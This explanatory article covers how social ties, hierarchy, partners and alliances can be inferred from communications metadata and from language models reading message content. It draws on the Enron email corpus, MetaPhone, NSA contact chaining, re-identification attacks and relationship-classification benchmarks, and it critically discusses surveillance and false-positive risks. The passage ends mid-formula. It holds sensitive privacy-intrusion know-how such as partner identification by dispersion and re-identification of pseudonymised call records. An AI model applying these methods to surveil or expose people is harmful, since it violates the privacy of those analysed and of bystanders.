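# AI inference of social networks and loyalties from private communications

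## What can be inferred about people from their private messages?

Emails, chats and call records contain evidence about people and their relationships. Someone with a message corpus (a collection of messages among a set of people, such as a company's email or the chats on a seized phone) can try to work out who knows whom, who gives the orders, who is allied with whom and who might betray the group. Researchers have long done part of this using only records of who contacted whom. Large language models (LLMs), which are AI models trained on text, can now also read the messages themselves, in quantities no team of human readers could manage, and answer questions about them without task-specific training. Their conclusions are much more reliable for some kinds of questions than for others.

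Ruth, Omar, Lena and Tom are four invented colleagues. At 9:02 on a Monday, Ruth writes to the other three that the client wants the budget on Thursday and that Omar should send her the figures by noon. Omar replies only to her: "Of course. Sorry, you should have had them Friday." At 9:11 Lena writes to Omar that this is the third week running, and that if on Thursday they both tell Ruth it can't be done, she can't blame either of them. Omar agrees, says he has stopped caring what happens to the company, and asks whether Saturday with the kids is still on. Lena sends Tom the same proposal at 9:16 and gets no reply. At 9:40 Ruth asks Tom whether anyone is unhappy about the deadline, and he answers, "Not that I've heard."

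The existence of a tie, or relationship between two people, is the easiest thing to infer from these seven messages. Every pair has a tie except Omar and Tom, who never write to each other. The strength of a tie is less certain. By a simple count, Ruth and Tom are closest, with three messages between them, while Omar and Lena have two, but anyone who had read the messages would judge Omar and Lena to be closer.

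Tie type, the kind of relationship between two people, takes more guesswork. Omar and Lena sound like friends whose children play together, but a divorced couple arranging a handover could write the same line about Saturday. Ruth sets deadlines and Omar apologises to her, so she probably has authority over him, though she might be a project coordinator with no say over his job. Omar and Lena are allies in the sense that they are coordinating toward a shared aim, which would be true even if they disliked each other. Omar also seems disaffected, but he could have written "stopped caring" because he is about to resign or because he was having a bad day. Tom's answer to Ruth was a lie only if he had read Lena's message, and the exchange doesn't show whether he had.

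These inferences range from whether two people are connected to whether one of them is lying. Those closer to lie detection depend less on what the messages record and more on what the writers were thinking.

### Networks, content and metadata

Researchers usually draw a group like this as a network, with people as points and ties as lines between them. A line can have a direction, to distinguish Lena's message to Tom from one he sends her. It can also have a weight, for the strength of the tie, and a sign. *Structural balance in complex networks* (2026), a review of signed networks, uses an entry A<sub>ij</sub> that is 0 if persons i and j have no tie, +1 if the tie is positive and −1 if it is negative.

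Knowing whether ties are positive or negative helps in inferring alliances because it allows a guess about a tie nobody has observed. According to balance theory, as described in *Nonparametric Inference for Balance in Signed Networks* (2024), two friends of the same person tend to get on with each other, and so do two people who share an enemy. In both cases, the product of the triangle's three signs is positive. If Omar and Lena are both at odds with Ruth, the theory predicts a positive tie between them, though this is only a tendency. A weaker version from 1967 also allows three people who are all enemies of one another. A positive tie also isn't necessarily an alliance, since friends often have no common project.

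Researchers have to decide how to turn messages into links in a network, and their decisions are partly arbitrary. In *Network Analysis with the Enron Email Corpus*, Hardin, Sarkis and their undergraduate research circle (2014) counted an email sent directly as 1 and an email copied to n people as 1/√(1+n) for each of them, so a copy to three people counts half as much as a direct message. They chose the square root in a discussion with their students and note that other groups might well choose differently.

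All of this except the signs can come from metadata, the data about a message other than its content: who contacted whom, when, how often and for how long. British law makes nearly the same distinction. The UK government's *Notices regime code of practice* describes "communications data" as the who, when, where and how of a communication, but not what anyone said or wrote. In the office example, some of the metadata is revealing, such as the fact that Lena left Ruth off her message and wrote to Omar and Tom within five minutes. But a call log doesn't show whether two people spent an hour quarrelling or courting.

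### Where the right answers come from

Testing how well a model draws any of these conclusions requires ground truth, meaning independently known correct answers. For contact this is easy, because the message log records who wrote to whom. For the strength of a relationship, researchers mostly use how often people write to each other. *Layered Ego Networks in Email Communication* (Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues, 2026) starts from a standard scheme in which a person is in touch with about 5 people at least weekly, 15 at least monthly, 50 at least every six months and 150 at least yearly. Frequency is a workable substitute for strength, but it misses close old friends who write only twice a year.

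The obvious way to label the type of relationship between two people is to ask them, but they often disagree. In *Are You Your Friends' Friend?*, Almaatouq, Radaelli and colleagues (2016) asked 84 students on a management course to rate one another from "I do not know this person" to "One of my best friends", and to predict the ratings they would get back. When students named someone as a friend, they expected the other to do the same in 94 percent of cases. Only 53 percent of the friendships were mutual, and in five other surveys that the team analysed the share ranged from 34 to 53 percent. A model scored on such labels can therefore be marked wrong for a sensible reading of the messages. Marriage and kinship are easier to label because they leave official records.

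Authority also has an official record, the organisation chart, but few outsiders see one alongside the organisation's email. Josephs, Peng and Crawford (2022), in *Communication network dynamics in a large organizational hierarchy*, obtained the reporting lines and email traffic of 241,718 Microsoft employees. The email data contained only monthly message counts for each pair of people, with no text. Another limitation is that a chart records formal rank, which is not quite the same as power.

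A joint vote or joint letter sometimes reveals an alliance. Loyalty is the hardest to verify because it is a disposition to stay when leaving or betraying would benefit the person. Most people in most message corpora never face that choice where a researcher can see it, so there is usually no known answer to check an inference against. Lies are nearly as hard to verify, because the researcher has to know what the sender believed at the time.

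### How to read the scores

Suppose a model reads a company's email and flags employees as planning a betrayal. Precision is the share of flagged employees who are planning one. Recall is the share of employees planning one whom the model flags. The false-alarm rate is the share of innocent employees whom it flags. This rate is easily confused with the share of flagged employees who are innocent, but the two can be very different.

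What connects them is the base rate, the share of all cases in which the thing sought is present. Write b for the base rate, r for recall and f for the false-alarm rate. Correct flags then make up rb of all cases, and false flags make up f(1 − b), so

precision = rb / (rb + f(1 − b)).

A model's precision, the share of its flags that are correct, depends on how common betrayal is, so a precision figure from a balanced laboratory test is a poor guide to performance on a real workforce. Suppose 100 of a company's 10,000 employees, or 1 percent, are planning a betrayal. A model with 90 percent recall and a 5 percent false-alarm rate would flag 90 of them, along with 495 of the 9,900 who are planning nothing. Only about 15 percent of its 585 flags would be correct. On a test set in which half the people are planning a betrayal, the same model's precision would be about 95 percent.

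In *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits* (2025), a study of what criminals could do with language models, Carlini, Nasr and colleagues had a model search a million random web images for sensitive material. It flagged 210 as financially sensitive, and on inspection 12 of them were. The false-alarm rate was very low, around one in 5,000, but precision was only about 6 percent. Recall is unknown because the team inspected only the flagged images.

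Tasks with several possible answers, such as classifying the type of tie, need another score. F1 combines precision and recall for one class into a single number, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which is low if either is low. Macro F1 is the plain average of the F1 scores of all classes, so rare classes count as much as common ones. If 90 of 100 ties are between colleagues and 10 between relatives, a program that always answers "colleague" is right 90 percent of the time, but its F1 is 0.95 for colleagues and 0 for relatives, which gives a macro F1 of 0.47.

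### The Enron emails

Much of what researchers know about inferring relationships from email comes from one company, Enron, an American energy firm that went bankrupt in late 2001 after accounting fraud. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission obtained and published the company's email during its investigation. According to the Library of Congress's catalogue entry, *Enron email dataset* (2015), a researcher at MIT later bought the data, staff at the research institute SRI repaired its many faults, and the usual version now holds about half a million messages, without attachments, from some 150 people, mostly senior management.

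The size of the Enron corpus varies a good deal with how it is cleaned, so two studies of it may not use the same messages. Klimt and Yang (2004), in *Introducing the Enron Corpus*, started with 619,446 messages from 158 users and kept 200,399 after they removed computer-generated folders, many of which were full of duplicates. Di Cursi and colleagues, who needed complete mailboxes and a clear sender and recipient, used 91,990 messages.

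Researchers still use the Enron emails because there are few alternatives, and those have drawbacks. McKechnie, McDonald and Macdonald (2026), in *A Sensitivity-Aware Test Collection for Search Among Personal Information*, chose Enron because it is real, free and has no restrictive licence. The main alternative is the *Avocado Research Email Collection* (2015), by Oard, Webber and colleagues, which contains emails from 279 accounts at a defunct technology company identified by a pseudonym. Avocado costs about $1,500, and users have to sign two agreements. McKechnie and colleagues point out that its licence forbids sharing the documents, so researchers can't pay crowdworkers to label them. A newer archive, Jmail, also became public through a legal investigation. It has 287,630 usable emails, but they all revolve around one exceptionally busy person and are partly redacted. In November 2026,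 Hong and Li were still using Enron in *Personalized Language Models for One-to-Many Private Communications*, which tested a current OpenAI model on how people write to different contacts, using 1,020 message-and-reply pairs from eight Enron users.

The dataset has serious drawbacks. *Per-sender neural network classifiers for email authorship validation* (2025) notes that a few executives and managers wrote most of the messages. Josephs and colleagues add that the firm's full hierarchy isn't public, and that habits in a "uniquely dysfunctional corporate environment" may not carry over to healthier ones. The most sensitive messages are probably under-represented, because some employees asked for their messages to be removed, and *Advancing the State-of-the-Art in Empirical Privacy Auditing* (2026) deliberately uses the 2015 version that honours those requests. People also wrote email differently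 in 2001, before most of them had chat apps.

A language model that correctly identifies a conspirator at Enron may be drawing on its training data rather than inferring the answer from the messages. The Enron emails are part of the Pile, a well-known collection of training text, and the scandal is covered extensively in books and news archives.

### Surveillance and spying

The security technologist Bruce Schneier bases a political argument on the difference between metadata and content. He made it in a 2023 Slate essay, *The Internet Enabled Mass Surveillance. AI Will Enable Mass Spying*, and again in a 2025 law journal article, *AI and Spying*. He writes that a private detective hired to spy on someone would bug the house, tap the phone and report what the person said, while the same detective hired for surveillance would report where the person went, whom they talked to and what they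 bought.

Surveillance used to mean following people around, but phones, payment cards and online services now record much of what people do automatically. Spying on conversations still took human labour. A government could tap any number of phones, but somebody had to listen to the calls and make sense of them. Schneier thinks this need for labour has always kept spying from becoming a mass activity. In his view, language models remove it because they summarise and sort conversations well and can run in millions of copies. They can also go back through anything that somebody has saved. His examples include finding an organisation's structure by looking for a person who gives similar instructions to a group, finding confidants by looking at who hears secrets, and following alliances as they form and break.

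A person reading one Enron message a minute, eight hours a day, would need about four working years to read all half million. Carlini and colleagues put the cost of searching the whole corpus for passwords, card numbers and similar data at $60 to $100 with the cheap models of early 2025. Working out relationships took a stronger model, which would have cost several thousand dollars to run on everyone's mail. That model could, unprompted, distinguish one employee's spouse from the colleague he was having an affair with, using hints scattered across his mail.

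Schneier's argument is weaker on accuracy. He grants that the tools miss things and make mistakes, and answers that humans do too. But his answer leaves out a side effect of expensive human spying. Agencies that could afford to listen to only a few people had a reason to pick those they already suspected, among whom the base rate is comparatively high. Once reading messages costs almost nothing, agencies are tempted to read everyone's, and the base rate falls sharply. By the formula above, a model exactly as accurate as the old human listener would then produce a far larger share of false accusations. A blackmailer can dismiss these as wasted attempts, but a government that acts on its flags harms the people it wrongly flags.

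## How much does it reveal to know only who contacted whom?

Governments and phone companies could analyse contact records long before software could analyse what people said, and the law has tended to protect these records less than content. Chicago Policy Review's *Metadata* (2016) reports the usual justification that phone records contain no names or other identifying details, so collecting them intrudes little on people's privacy. Researchers have tested this by trying to recover names, marriages, friendships and company hierarchies from contact records alone. Names and close relationships are fairly easy to recover, but hierarchies are harder.

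### Close friends and partners

The simplest method is to rank each person's contacts by the number of calls or messages and treat those at the top as the closest. Analysts often first drop any pair in which only one side ever called, since many of those calls are sales calls or wrong numbers. Counting works because people don't spread their attention evenly. According to *The persistence of social signatures in human communication* (2012), a high proportion of each person's communication goes to a few contacts, and this pattern persists even when many of the contacts change.

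In late 2013, Stanford researchers Jonathan Mayer and Patrick Mutchler recruited several hundred volunteers to install MetaPhone, an Android app that copied their call and text logs and their Facebook details. *MetaPhone: Seeing Someone?* (Mayer and Mutchler, 2013) reported that, among volunteers who had a partner, over 60 percent called their partner's number more than any other, and over 70 percent texted it more than any other.

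It was harder to tell whether somebody had a partner at all. Mayer and Mutchler trained a simple classifier that compared each person's calling and texting habits with those of the five most similar people whose relationship status the researchers knew. At one setting, it identified about six in ten people with partners and mislabelled relatively few single people. At a looser setting, it identified more than eight in ten but mislabelled one in three single people. If half of a population is single, roughly three in ten of the people flagged as having a partner at the looser setting would be single.

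Call counts alone can't distinguish a spouse from a boss who rings all day. Timing and place help, because calls at ten on a Saturday night usually mean something different from calls at ten on a Tuesday morning. Eagle, Pentland and Lazer (2009), in *Inferring Friendship Network Structure by Using Mobile Phone Data*, tracked 94 people whose phones logged their calls and, over Bluetooth, which other participants were nearby. From these patterns they correctly inferred 95 percent of friendships. That figure is probably too high for contact records alone, which don't show who spends time near whom.

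Researchers can infer roughly where someone lives from a phone log with no location data. In 2016, Mayer, Mutchler and John Mitchell published the main MetaPhone paper, which used records of over 250,000 calls and 1.2 million texts, according to Stanford News' *Stanford computer scientists show telephone metadata can reveal surprisingly sensitive personal information*. They reasoned that people mostly call businesses close to home, so they looked up the businesses in each volunteer's log, found the largest geographical cluster and took its median location. This matched the city on the volunteer's Facebook profile in 57 percent of cases, according to Chicago Policy Review.

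### Finding a partner from shared friends

Someone who can see a whole network, and not just one person's log, can also draw inferences from how its members are connected. One measure is the number of friends that two people share, which network researchers call embeddedness. *Romantic Partnerships and the Dispersion of Social Ties* (Backstrom and Kleinberg, 2013) used Facebook data to show that embeddedness is a poor way to identify someone's partner. Colleagues and classmates come in clusters where most people know one another, so two of them can share dozens of friends without being close. A partner tends to know a few people from each part of someone's life, such as some colleagues, a sister and an old schoolfriend, and those people mostly don't know each other.

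Backstrom and Kleinberg's own measure, dispersion, captures this. Take a person u and a friend v, list their mutual friends, and go through every pair on the list. A pair scores 1 if the two are not friends and have no friend in common within u's network apart from u and v. Otherwise it scores 0. The dispersion of the tie, disp(u, v), is the total. Dividing it by the number of mutual friends, emb(u, v), gives the normalised dispersion:

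norm(u, v) = disp(u, v) / emb(u, v).

Suppose Tom, from the invented office, shares six friends with a colleague, all from work and all friends with one another. The embeddedness of that tie is 6 and its dispersion is 0. He shares only four friends with his wife: a colleague, his brother, a neighbour and a football teammate, who are strangers to each other and have no other friends in common. Four people make six pairs, so the dispersion is 6 and the normalised dispersion is 6/4 = 1.5. The colleague ranks first among Tom's friends by embeddedness, but his wife ranks first by dispersion.

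Backstrom and Kleinberg tested the measure on about 1.3 million Facebook users aged 20 or over who had between 50 and 2,000 friends and had named a partner on their profile. They hid the partner's identity and checked whether the top-ranked friend was the partner. Ranking by number of mutual friends picked the partner in 24.7 percent of cases, and normalised dispersion did so in 48.0 percent. A refined version, which gives extra weight to mutual friends who have dispersed ties to the user, reached 50.6 percent. Random guessing would have been right at most 2 percent of the time.

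Dispersion worked best for married users, at 60.7 percent. For people who were "in a relationship", it fell to 34.4 percent. Counting whose profiles they viewed did better, at 44.1 percent. Perhaps newer couples have not yet met each other's families and colleagues. Backstrom and Kleinberg also found that relationships with high dispersion were more likely to last, a modest sign that a network's shape contains some information about loyalty, at least between couples.

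The test is limited evidence about private messages. Everyone in it had a partner to find, and the ties were Facebook friendships, which people list even when they never write to each other. A phone company could compute dispersion from calls, but it would miss friends whom its customers see only in person or message through other services.

### Groups

Community detection divides a network into groups whose members contact one another more than they contact outsiders. The usual yardstick is modularity, which compares the links inside the groups with the number one would expect if the same people, with the same number of links each, had paired up at random. For a network with m links,

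Q = Σ [L<sub>c</sub>/m − (k<sub>c</sub>/2m)<sup>2</sup>],

where the sum runs over the groups, L<sub>c</sub> is the number of links inside group c, and k<sub>c</sub> is the sum of its members' individual link counts. A score of 0 means the grouping does no better than chance. A program tries many groupings and keeps the one with the highest score.

Suppose the example includes a fifth person, Nadia, who works for the client and is in touch only with Tom. There are now six ties, since Omar and Tom are the only two of the original four who are not in touch. The best grouping puts Ruth, Omar and Lena together and Tom with Nadia. Its modularity is 3/6 − (8/12)<sup>2</sup> + 1/6 − (4/12)<sup>2</sup>, or about 0.11. This grouping is a reasonable picture of who talks to whom, but it fails as a guide to alliances because it puts Omar and Lena with Ruth, whom they are planning to stand up to.

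Communities do match the formal division into teams, at least in a large company. Josephs and colleagues grouped Microsoft's employees by their actual teams and got a modularity of 0.64 for the email network, about as high as other researchers have obtained by searching for the best grouping. In the average team, 9.1 percent of pairs exchanged at least one email during the month, compared with an average of 0.2 percent for pairs from different teams.

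### Central people and bosses

To find important people in a network, researchers use measures of centrality, of which there are many. Degree is the simplest: the number of people with whom someone is in contact. Betweenness measures how often a person lies on the shortest route between two others. For a person v,

B(v) = Σ σ<sub>st</sub>(v) / σ<sub>st</sub>,

where the sum runs over all pairs of other people s and t, σ<sub>st</sub> is the number of shortest paths between them, and σ<sub>st</sub>(v) is the number of those that pass through v.

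In the five-person office, four pairs are not directly in touch. The shortest paths from Ruth to Nadia and from Lena to Nadia both run through Tom, which gives him 2 points. Omar and Tom are connected by two equally short paths, one through Ruth and one through Lena, so Ruth and Lena get half a point each. Omar and Nadia are also connected by two, Omar–Ruth–Tom–Nadia and Omar–Lena–Tom–Nadia. Tom is on both and gets another point, while Ruth and Lena are on one each and get another half point each.

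| Person | In touch with | Degree | Betweenness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth | Omar, Lena, Tom | 3 | 1 |
| Lena | Ruth, Omar, Tom | 3 | 1 |
| Tom | Ruth, Lena, Nadia | 3 | 3 |
| Omar | Ruth, Lena | 2 | 0 |
| Nadia | Tom | 1 | 0 |

Ruth sets the deadlines, yet she ties with Lena on both measures. Tom has the highest betweenness because he is the only one who deals with the client. An analyst could use that score to find whose departure would cut the office off from its client, but would be wrong to take Tom for the boss.

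Hardin and colleagues found something similar in Enron's email. They ranked 156 employees by six measures of centrality and listed the top ten for each. Only three board members appeared on any list. Kenneth Lay, the chairman, appeared once, seventh in betweenness. Greg Whalley, the president, also appeared once, eighth in closeness, which measures how few steps separate a person from everybody else. Stephen Kean, the chief of staff, made two lists. Jeff Dasovich, who handled relations with state governments, and Louise Kitchen, the chief operating officer of one of Enron's businesses, appeared most often, on five lists each.

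Lawyers and other legal staff filled 25 of the 60 places. Hardin and colleagues take the rankings to reflect what people did in the email network, not their position in management. That seems right, since contracts pass through a legal department whoever is in charge. Lay may also have done much of his business in person or through assistants, and an email log would miss both.

Rank affects email traffic on average. At Microsoft, Josephs and colleagues found that employees closer to the chief executive had more contacts and sent and received more email. The share of people who replied to senior employees was also larger than the share senior employees replied to. But averages over thousands of employees don't show who reports to whom.

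Josephs and colleagues tested whether two published methods could rebuild the reporting chart for each of 72 teams. One method assumes that two people are less likely to be in contact the further apart they are in the hierarchy. The other assumes that senior people are reluctant to contact their juniors, and looks for the ranking that best fits this. As a baseline, the researchers used a minimum spanning tree, which connects everyone without loops by keeping the links with the least email. Neither method consistently beat this baseline, even though it is poorly suited to finding managers, since people email each other the most when one reports directly to the other. The best results came from a maximum spanning tree, which keeps the links with the most email and uses no theory of hierarchy.

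Both assumptions were wrong at Microsoft. On the measure closest to the one the reluctance method uses, email going up the hierarchy did not differ significantly from email going down. The top and bottom of the hierarchy also had more contact than a steady decline with distance would predict. The maximum spanning tree still distinguished managers from other staff reasonably well, and it recovered the top of the chart better than the lower levels. More detailed metadata, such as how quickly people answer, might work better than the monthly totals that Josephs and colleagues had. But simple traffic counts are much better at showing which team people belong to than who leads it.

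### Putting names to numbers

Mayer and Mutchler tested the claim that phone records are anonymous by looking up 5,000 numbers from their volunteers' logs in three free sources, Yelp, Google Places and Facebook. They found names for 27.1 percent, according to *MetaPhone: The NSA's Got Your Number* (2013), a post on Mayer's blog, Web Policy. They then searched Google for a random 100 of the numbers, which took less than an hour. Together with the three earlier sources, these searches identified 73 of the 100. A cheap commercial directory, used alone, matched 74. In the 2016 paper, a combination of these methods identified 82 percent of numbers.

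Once a phone number has been matched to a name, the record of a single call can reveal nearly as much as its content. Web Policy's *MetaPhone: The Sensitivity of Telephone Metadata* (2014) points out that many organisations have a narrow purpose. Someone who rings a political campaign probably supports the candidate, and someone who talks at length with a religious institution probably shares its faith. These are guesses about typical callers, and they will be wrong about some people, such as a reporter who rings the campaign or a builder repairing the church roof.

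A company can block such lookups by replacing every phone number with a random code before it shares the data, but people's habits can still identify them. *Interaction data are identifiable even across long periods of time* (Creţu, Monti and colleagues, 2022) demonstrated this on 35 weeks of call and text records from 43,606 customers of a mobile carrier. In the paper's scenario, an attacker has coded records from the first 15 weeks and one later week of a known person's records, and tries to find that person in the older data, where all the codes are different.

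Creţu and colleagues used a graph neural network, a model that builds its description of each point in a network partly from the descriptions of neighbouring points. It starts with a list of numbers that summarise each person's calling and texting. It then combines this list with a weighted average of the lists of that person's contacts, and the output is a profile of the person for that week. During training, the model processes three profiles at a time: h and h⁺, which belong to the same person in different periods, and h⁻, which belongs to someone else. Training makes the following quantity as small as possible:

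max(0, ‖h − h⁺‖ − ‖h − h⁻‖ + λ).

The bars stand for the distance between two profiles. The quantity is zero only when h is closer to h⁺ than to h⁻ by at least the margin λ. The model therefore learns to place profiles of the same person near each other. The attacker identifies the target by taking the nearest profile in the coded data.

With only the target's own calls and texts, the nearest profile was the right one 14.7 percent of the time. When the attacker also had the calls and texts of the target's contacts, this rose to 52.4 percent, and the target was among the ten nearest profiles in 77.2 percent of cases. A random guess would be right once in 43,606 tries. Adding the calls and texts of those contacts' own contacts raised the rate of correct first matches only slightly, to 56.7 percent. People's habits changed slowly enough that the attack still identified 24 percent of them after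 20 weeks.

These figures apply only when the target is somewhere in the coded data. An attacker who doesn't know whether the target was even a customer would make additional mistakes, because some profile will always be the closest match, even if the target isn't there. The stronger attack also requires records of what the target's contacts were doing. A phone company or messaging service may have these, but a jealous spouse would not. Encrypting the messages would not stop the attack, because it doesn't use their content.

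### People who never handed over their data

A contact record describes at least two people, and only one of them needs to give it away. Houssiau, Sapieżyński and colleagues (2023), in *Detrimental network effects in privacy*, worked out how far this goes in the case of Cambridge Analytica, the British company that harvested Facebook profiles through an app. About 270,000 people installed the app, which also collected information about their friends. If a random share p of users installs such an app, someone who has d friends and did not install it gets caught with a probability of about

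1 − (1 − p)<sup>d</sup>.

The risk grows quickly with the number of friends. Houssiau and colleagues estimate it at 12.3 percent for a user with 100 friends and 48.2 percent for one with 500. Their model predicted that the app would reach 68.0 million profiles, and Facebook reported 70.6 million affected accounts in the United States. The match is encouraging, but they point out that it is a single case.

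All of those people had joined Facebook. David Garcia (2017), in *Leaking Privacy and Shadow Profiles in Online Social Networks*, studied people who had not joined a network. A shadow profile is a set of facts that a service infers about a non-user from what its users share. Garcia used the history of a defunct social network to test whether data from its members at each stage of its growth could predict the sexual orientation and relationship status of people outside it. The data could predict both to some extent, because both traits are related to those of a person's friends. The predictions improved as the network grew and as more of its members shared their contact lists. Staying off a service therefore protects a person only partly, and the degree of protection depends on what their friends do.

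### Contact chaining

The best-known government use of metadata is contact chaining, which means following contact records from one person to their contacts, then to those people's contacts, and so on. The US National Security Agency (NSA) did this with bulk records of domestic phone calls. *MetaPhone: The NSA Three-Hop* (Mayer and Mutchler, 2013) describes the procedure from declassified documents. The agency started from a "seed" number that it had some reason to connect with terrorism, and could then go up to three steps, or hops, away. One call in the previous five years appears to have been enough to make a hop.

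If everyone has 40 contacts, one hop reaches 40 people, two hops reach 40 × 40 = 1,600, and three reach 40 × 40 × 40 = 64,000. With d contacts each, h hops reach d<sup>h</sup> people. A widely quoted figure of 2.5 million people comes from multiplying by 40 once more, because the records of everyone at the third hop also list the numbers those people called. The totals depend heavily on the number of contacts assumed. PBS reported that a presidential review board assumed 100 each and so arrived at 10,000 people at two hops.

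Multiplying in this way counts many people more than once, because each contact's own contacts include the seed, and friends of the same person tend to know each other. Suppose that, of each contact's 40 contacts, one is the seed and 10 are also contacts of the seed. That leaves 29 links each to new people, or 40 × 29 = 1,160 links in all. If each new person is linked to two of the seed's contacts, the second hop adds 580 people, not 1,600. Suppose the overlap is similar at the next step, so that each of the 580 has two contacts among the seed's contacts, 10 among the 580, and 28 new ones who are each reached twice. The third hop then adds 580 × 28 / 2 = 8,120 people, not 64,000.

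Real phone networks also contain hubs, numbers that a huge number of people call, which link people who have never called each other. Over 90 percent of the MetaPhone volunteers belonged to one connected network because they had called the same voicemail systems, delivery companies and other shared numbers. Mayer and Mutchler had expected a fragmented network, since only one pair of volunteers had ever called each other. T-Mobile's voicemail number alone linked 17.5 percent of the volunteers. On average, each volunteer was two hops away from more than a tenth of the others. The volunteers were not a representative sample of Americans, but voicemail and robocalls are common outside this group too.

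The 2016 MetaPhone paper estimated that, until 2013, the rules gave NSA analysts legal access to the phone records of most of the US population. The government later cut the limit to two hops, and a proposed change would have reduced the period covered from five years to 18 months. According to Chicago Policy Review, Mayer and colleagues calculated that one seed would still give access to the records of about 25,000 subscribers under these tighter rules, even with nationwide hubs removed. That is far more than the 1,600 people two hops would reach if everyone had 40 contacts, probably in part because people differ greatly in how many contacts they have. Someone with 400 contacts is on ten times as many contact lists as someone with 40, so a chain is more likely to reach that person and then spreads to more people.

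Houssiau and colleagues found the same rapid growth in a real mobile network of 1.4 million people. They simulated an agency that monitored about 140 randomly chosen phones, or 0.01 percent of the total. Over a month, the agency could observe 18.6 percent of all communications in the network under a two-hop rule and 86.6 percent under a three-hop rule.

These are all estimates of what the rules would let an agency see, which may be much more than it looked at. Mayer and Mutchler noted that they could not know how the NSA used its authority, and that its staff may have excluded hubs. PBS reported that the review board found the agency made a third hop in only "a very few instances". But unless an agency has to remove hubs, a limit on hops protects people much less than it appears to, and Mutchler told Inverse that hubs make such limits "mostly useless".

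Being two hops from a suspect is also extremely weak evidence against anyone. If the suspect had five accomplices among the 25,000 people within two hops, treating all of those people as accomplices would be wrong 99.98 percent of the time. To narrow the list, an analyst needs to know more, such as how often and at what hours people were in touch, or what they wrote.

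## Can models tell what two people are to each other, and who has the power?

Contact records can show that two people are close, but they rarely show whether the two are married, related or plotting together, and they don't reliably show who leads a team. The text of messages should help with both. In published tests, language models recognise types of relationship fairly well in film dialogue but badly in transcripts of short real conversations, where human readers also do badly. The models have more trouble judging which of two people has power over the other. Older programs trained on Enron's email could pick the senior of two people about four times in five, but only among pairs in which one was known to outrank the other.

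### Friends, relatives and strangers

Guan, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Who Are They to Each Other?*, tested language models on 607 real face-to-face conversations from Seamless Interaction, a collection of recordings in which the relationship between the two speakers is documented. The models read each transcript and judged whether the speakers already knew each other and, if so, how.

The speakers knew each other in 441 of the conversations, or 72.7 percent. GPT-5 mini, a small OpenAI model, was right 67.7 percent of the time, so it would have been more accurate if it had answered "familiar" every time. It did get something from the transcripts, though, because its macro F1 was 60.4 percent, compared with 42 percent for always answering "familiar" (the average of 84 percent for familiar pairs and 0 for strangers). The model recognised some of the strangers but mislabelled a larger number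 of acquaintances.

It did worse on the type of tie:

| Tie type | Conversations | Share GPT-5 mini identified |
|---|---|---|
| Friends | 273 | 62.6% |
| Family | 102 | 2.0% |
| Romantic partners | 51 | 25.5% |
| Coworkers | 15 | 13.3% |

Overall, the model was right in 42.6 percent of these conversations, while always answering "friends" would have been right in 61.9 percent. It was right for only two of the 102 family conversations. This may be partly because the possible answers included "siblings" and "parent/child" as well as a general family category, so the model may have lost marks for being more specific than the label. The published macro F1 for tie type, 11.3 percent, also seems too low. It matches the sum of the four F1 scores divided by ten, while the figures for audio models match a sum divided by four. Dividing by four gives 28 percent, close to the 29 percent of an OpenAI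 audio model that had both the recording and the transcript.

Using a stronger model, GPT-5.4, did not help. It scored 65.7 percent on whether the speakers knew each other and 41.4 percent on the type of tie between them. At its highest reasoning setting, these scores fell to 62.2 and 25.5 percent. Guan and colleagues suggest that the task depends less on long chains of deduction than on combining faint evidence from many points in a conversation.

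Guan and colleagues also had several copies of GPT-5 mini work together. In ordinary multi-agent debate, three copies answer separately, read one another's answers, revise their answers twice and then vote. The researchers designed one version in which the copies play a linguist, a sociologist and a psychologist, and another in which each copy rates the conversation according to a different theory of relationships. A knockout tournament worked best on transcripts. Three copies answer, a judge compares the answers in pairs and eliminates one copy, and the remaining two revise before a final comparison. The tournament raised accuracy to 71.2 percent on familiarity and 46.0 percent on tie type, both still below what the two constant answers would have scored. The version with the linguist, sociologist and psychologist correctly identified 11 of the 102 family conversations, compared with two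 for a single copy.

Gains of a few points could easily be noise. *DyShip* (Sturges, Thebaud and colleagues, 2026) draws its 607 conversations from only 55 pairs of people, so a model that misreads one pair can get many conversations wrong.

The task is also hard for people. Guan and colleagues recruited 27 native English speakers to judge 50 of the conversations. Nine read transcripts, nine listened to recordings and nine did both. The transcript readers judged familiarity correctly 70.6 percent of the time and tie type 29.6 percent of the time. A single copy of GPT-5 mini scored 76.0 and 48.7 percent on the same conversations. But 37 of the 50 pairs knew each other, so always answering "familiar" would have scored 74 percent. The human figures are also averages of individual votes, and a panel that pooled its votes might have done better. The readers agreed only slightly more often than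 chance, at 0.21 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

Agreement was higher among people who heard the recordings, at 0.34, and they distinguished friends from strangers more evenly than any of the audio models did. Voices seem to contain information that transcripts lose. Sturges and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the sound, but not the words, of 41,852 other conversations in the same collection. Their best classifier correctly identified whether the speakers knew each other in 87.8 percent of the 607 test conversations, compared with 75.0 percent for the best language model given both sound and transcript.

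That comparison favours the classifiers, which had thousands of labelled examples from the same collection, while the language models had none. The classifiers may also have learned features of the recordings, such as differences between studios that recorded friends and strangers in different proportions. On whether two speakers were related, the best single classifier reached 85.2 percent. But only 102 of the 607 conversations were between relatives, so always answering "not related" would have scored 83.2 percent. Still, an agency that records phone calls may be able to learn more about ties from how people sound than from a transcript of what they said.

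### Twenty seconds of small talk

*FriendBench* (Girard, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) used the same collection for a more tightly controlled test. The researchers chose 96 pairs, half of them strangers, balanced across three recording sites and by gender. Every pair was playing an ice-breaker game with questions such as whether they would rather fly or be invisible. The researchers took a 20-second clip of each pair and had 26 models from seven companies judge whether the two had met before. About 90 people rated the clips in each format, and the researchers also took the majority vote on each clip.

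| Format | Average person | Majority vote | Best model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript | 49.9% | 51.0% | 56.2% |
| Sound | 56.3% | 63.5% | 66.7% |
| Video with sound | 60.9% | 71.9% | 66.7% |

On transcripts, neither people nor any model scored significantly better than the 50 percent expected from guessing. The best models and the majority votes did not differ significantly in any format. People scored higher when they could see the speakers, but the top model score stayed the same.

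Most of the models that read transcripts were strongly biased toward "stranger". Claude Opus 4.8, for example, was right about 89.6 percent of the strangers and 14.6 percent of the acquaintances. To separate this bias from real ability, Girard and colleagues used two measures from signal detection theory. Let H be the share of familiar pairs that a model recognises and F the share of strangers that it wrongly calls familiar. Then

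d′ = z(H) − z(F) and c = −[z(H) + z(F)] / 2,

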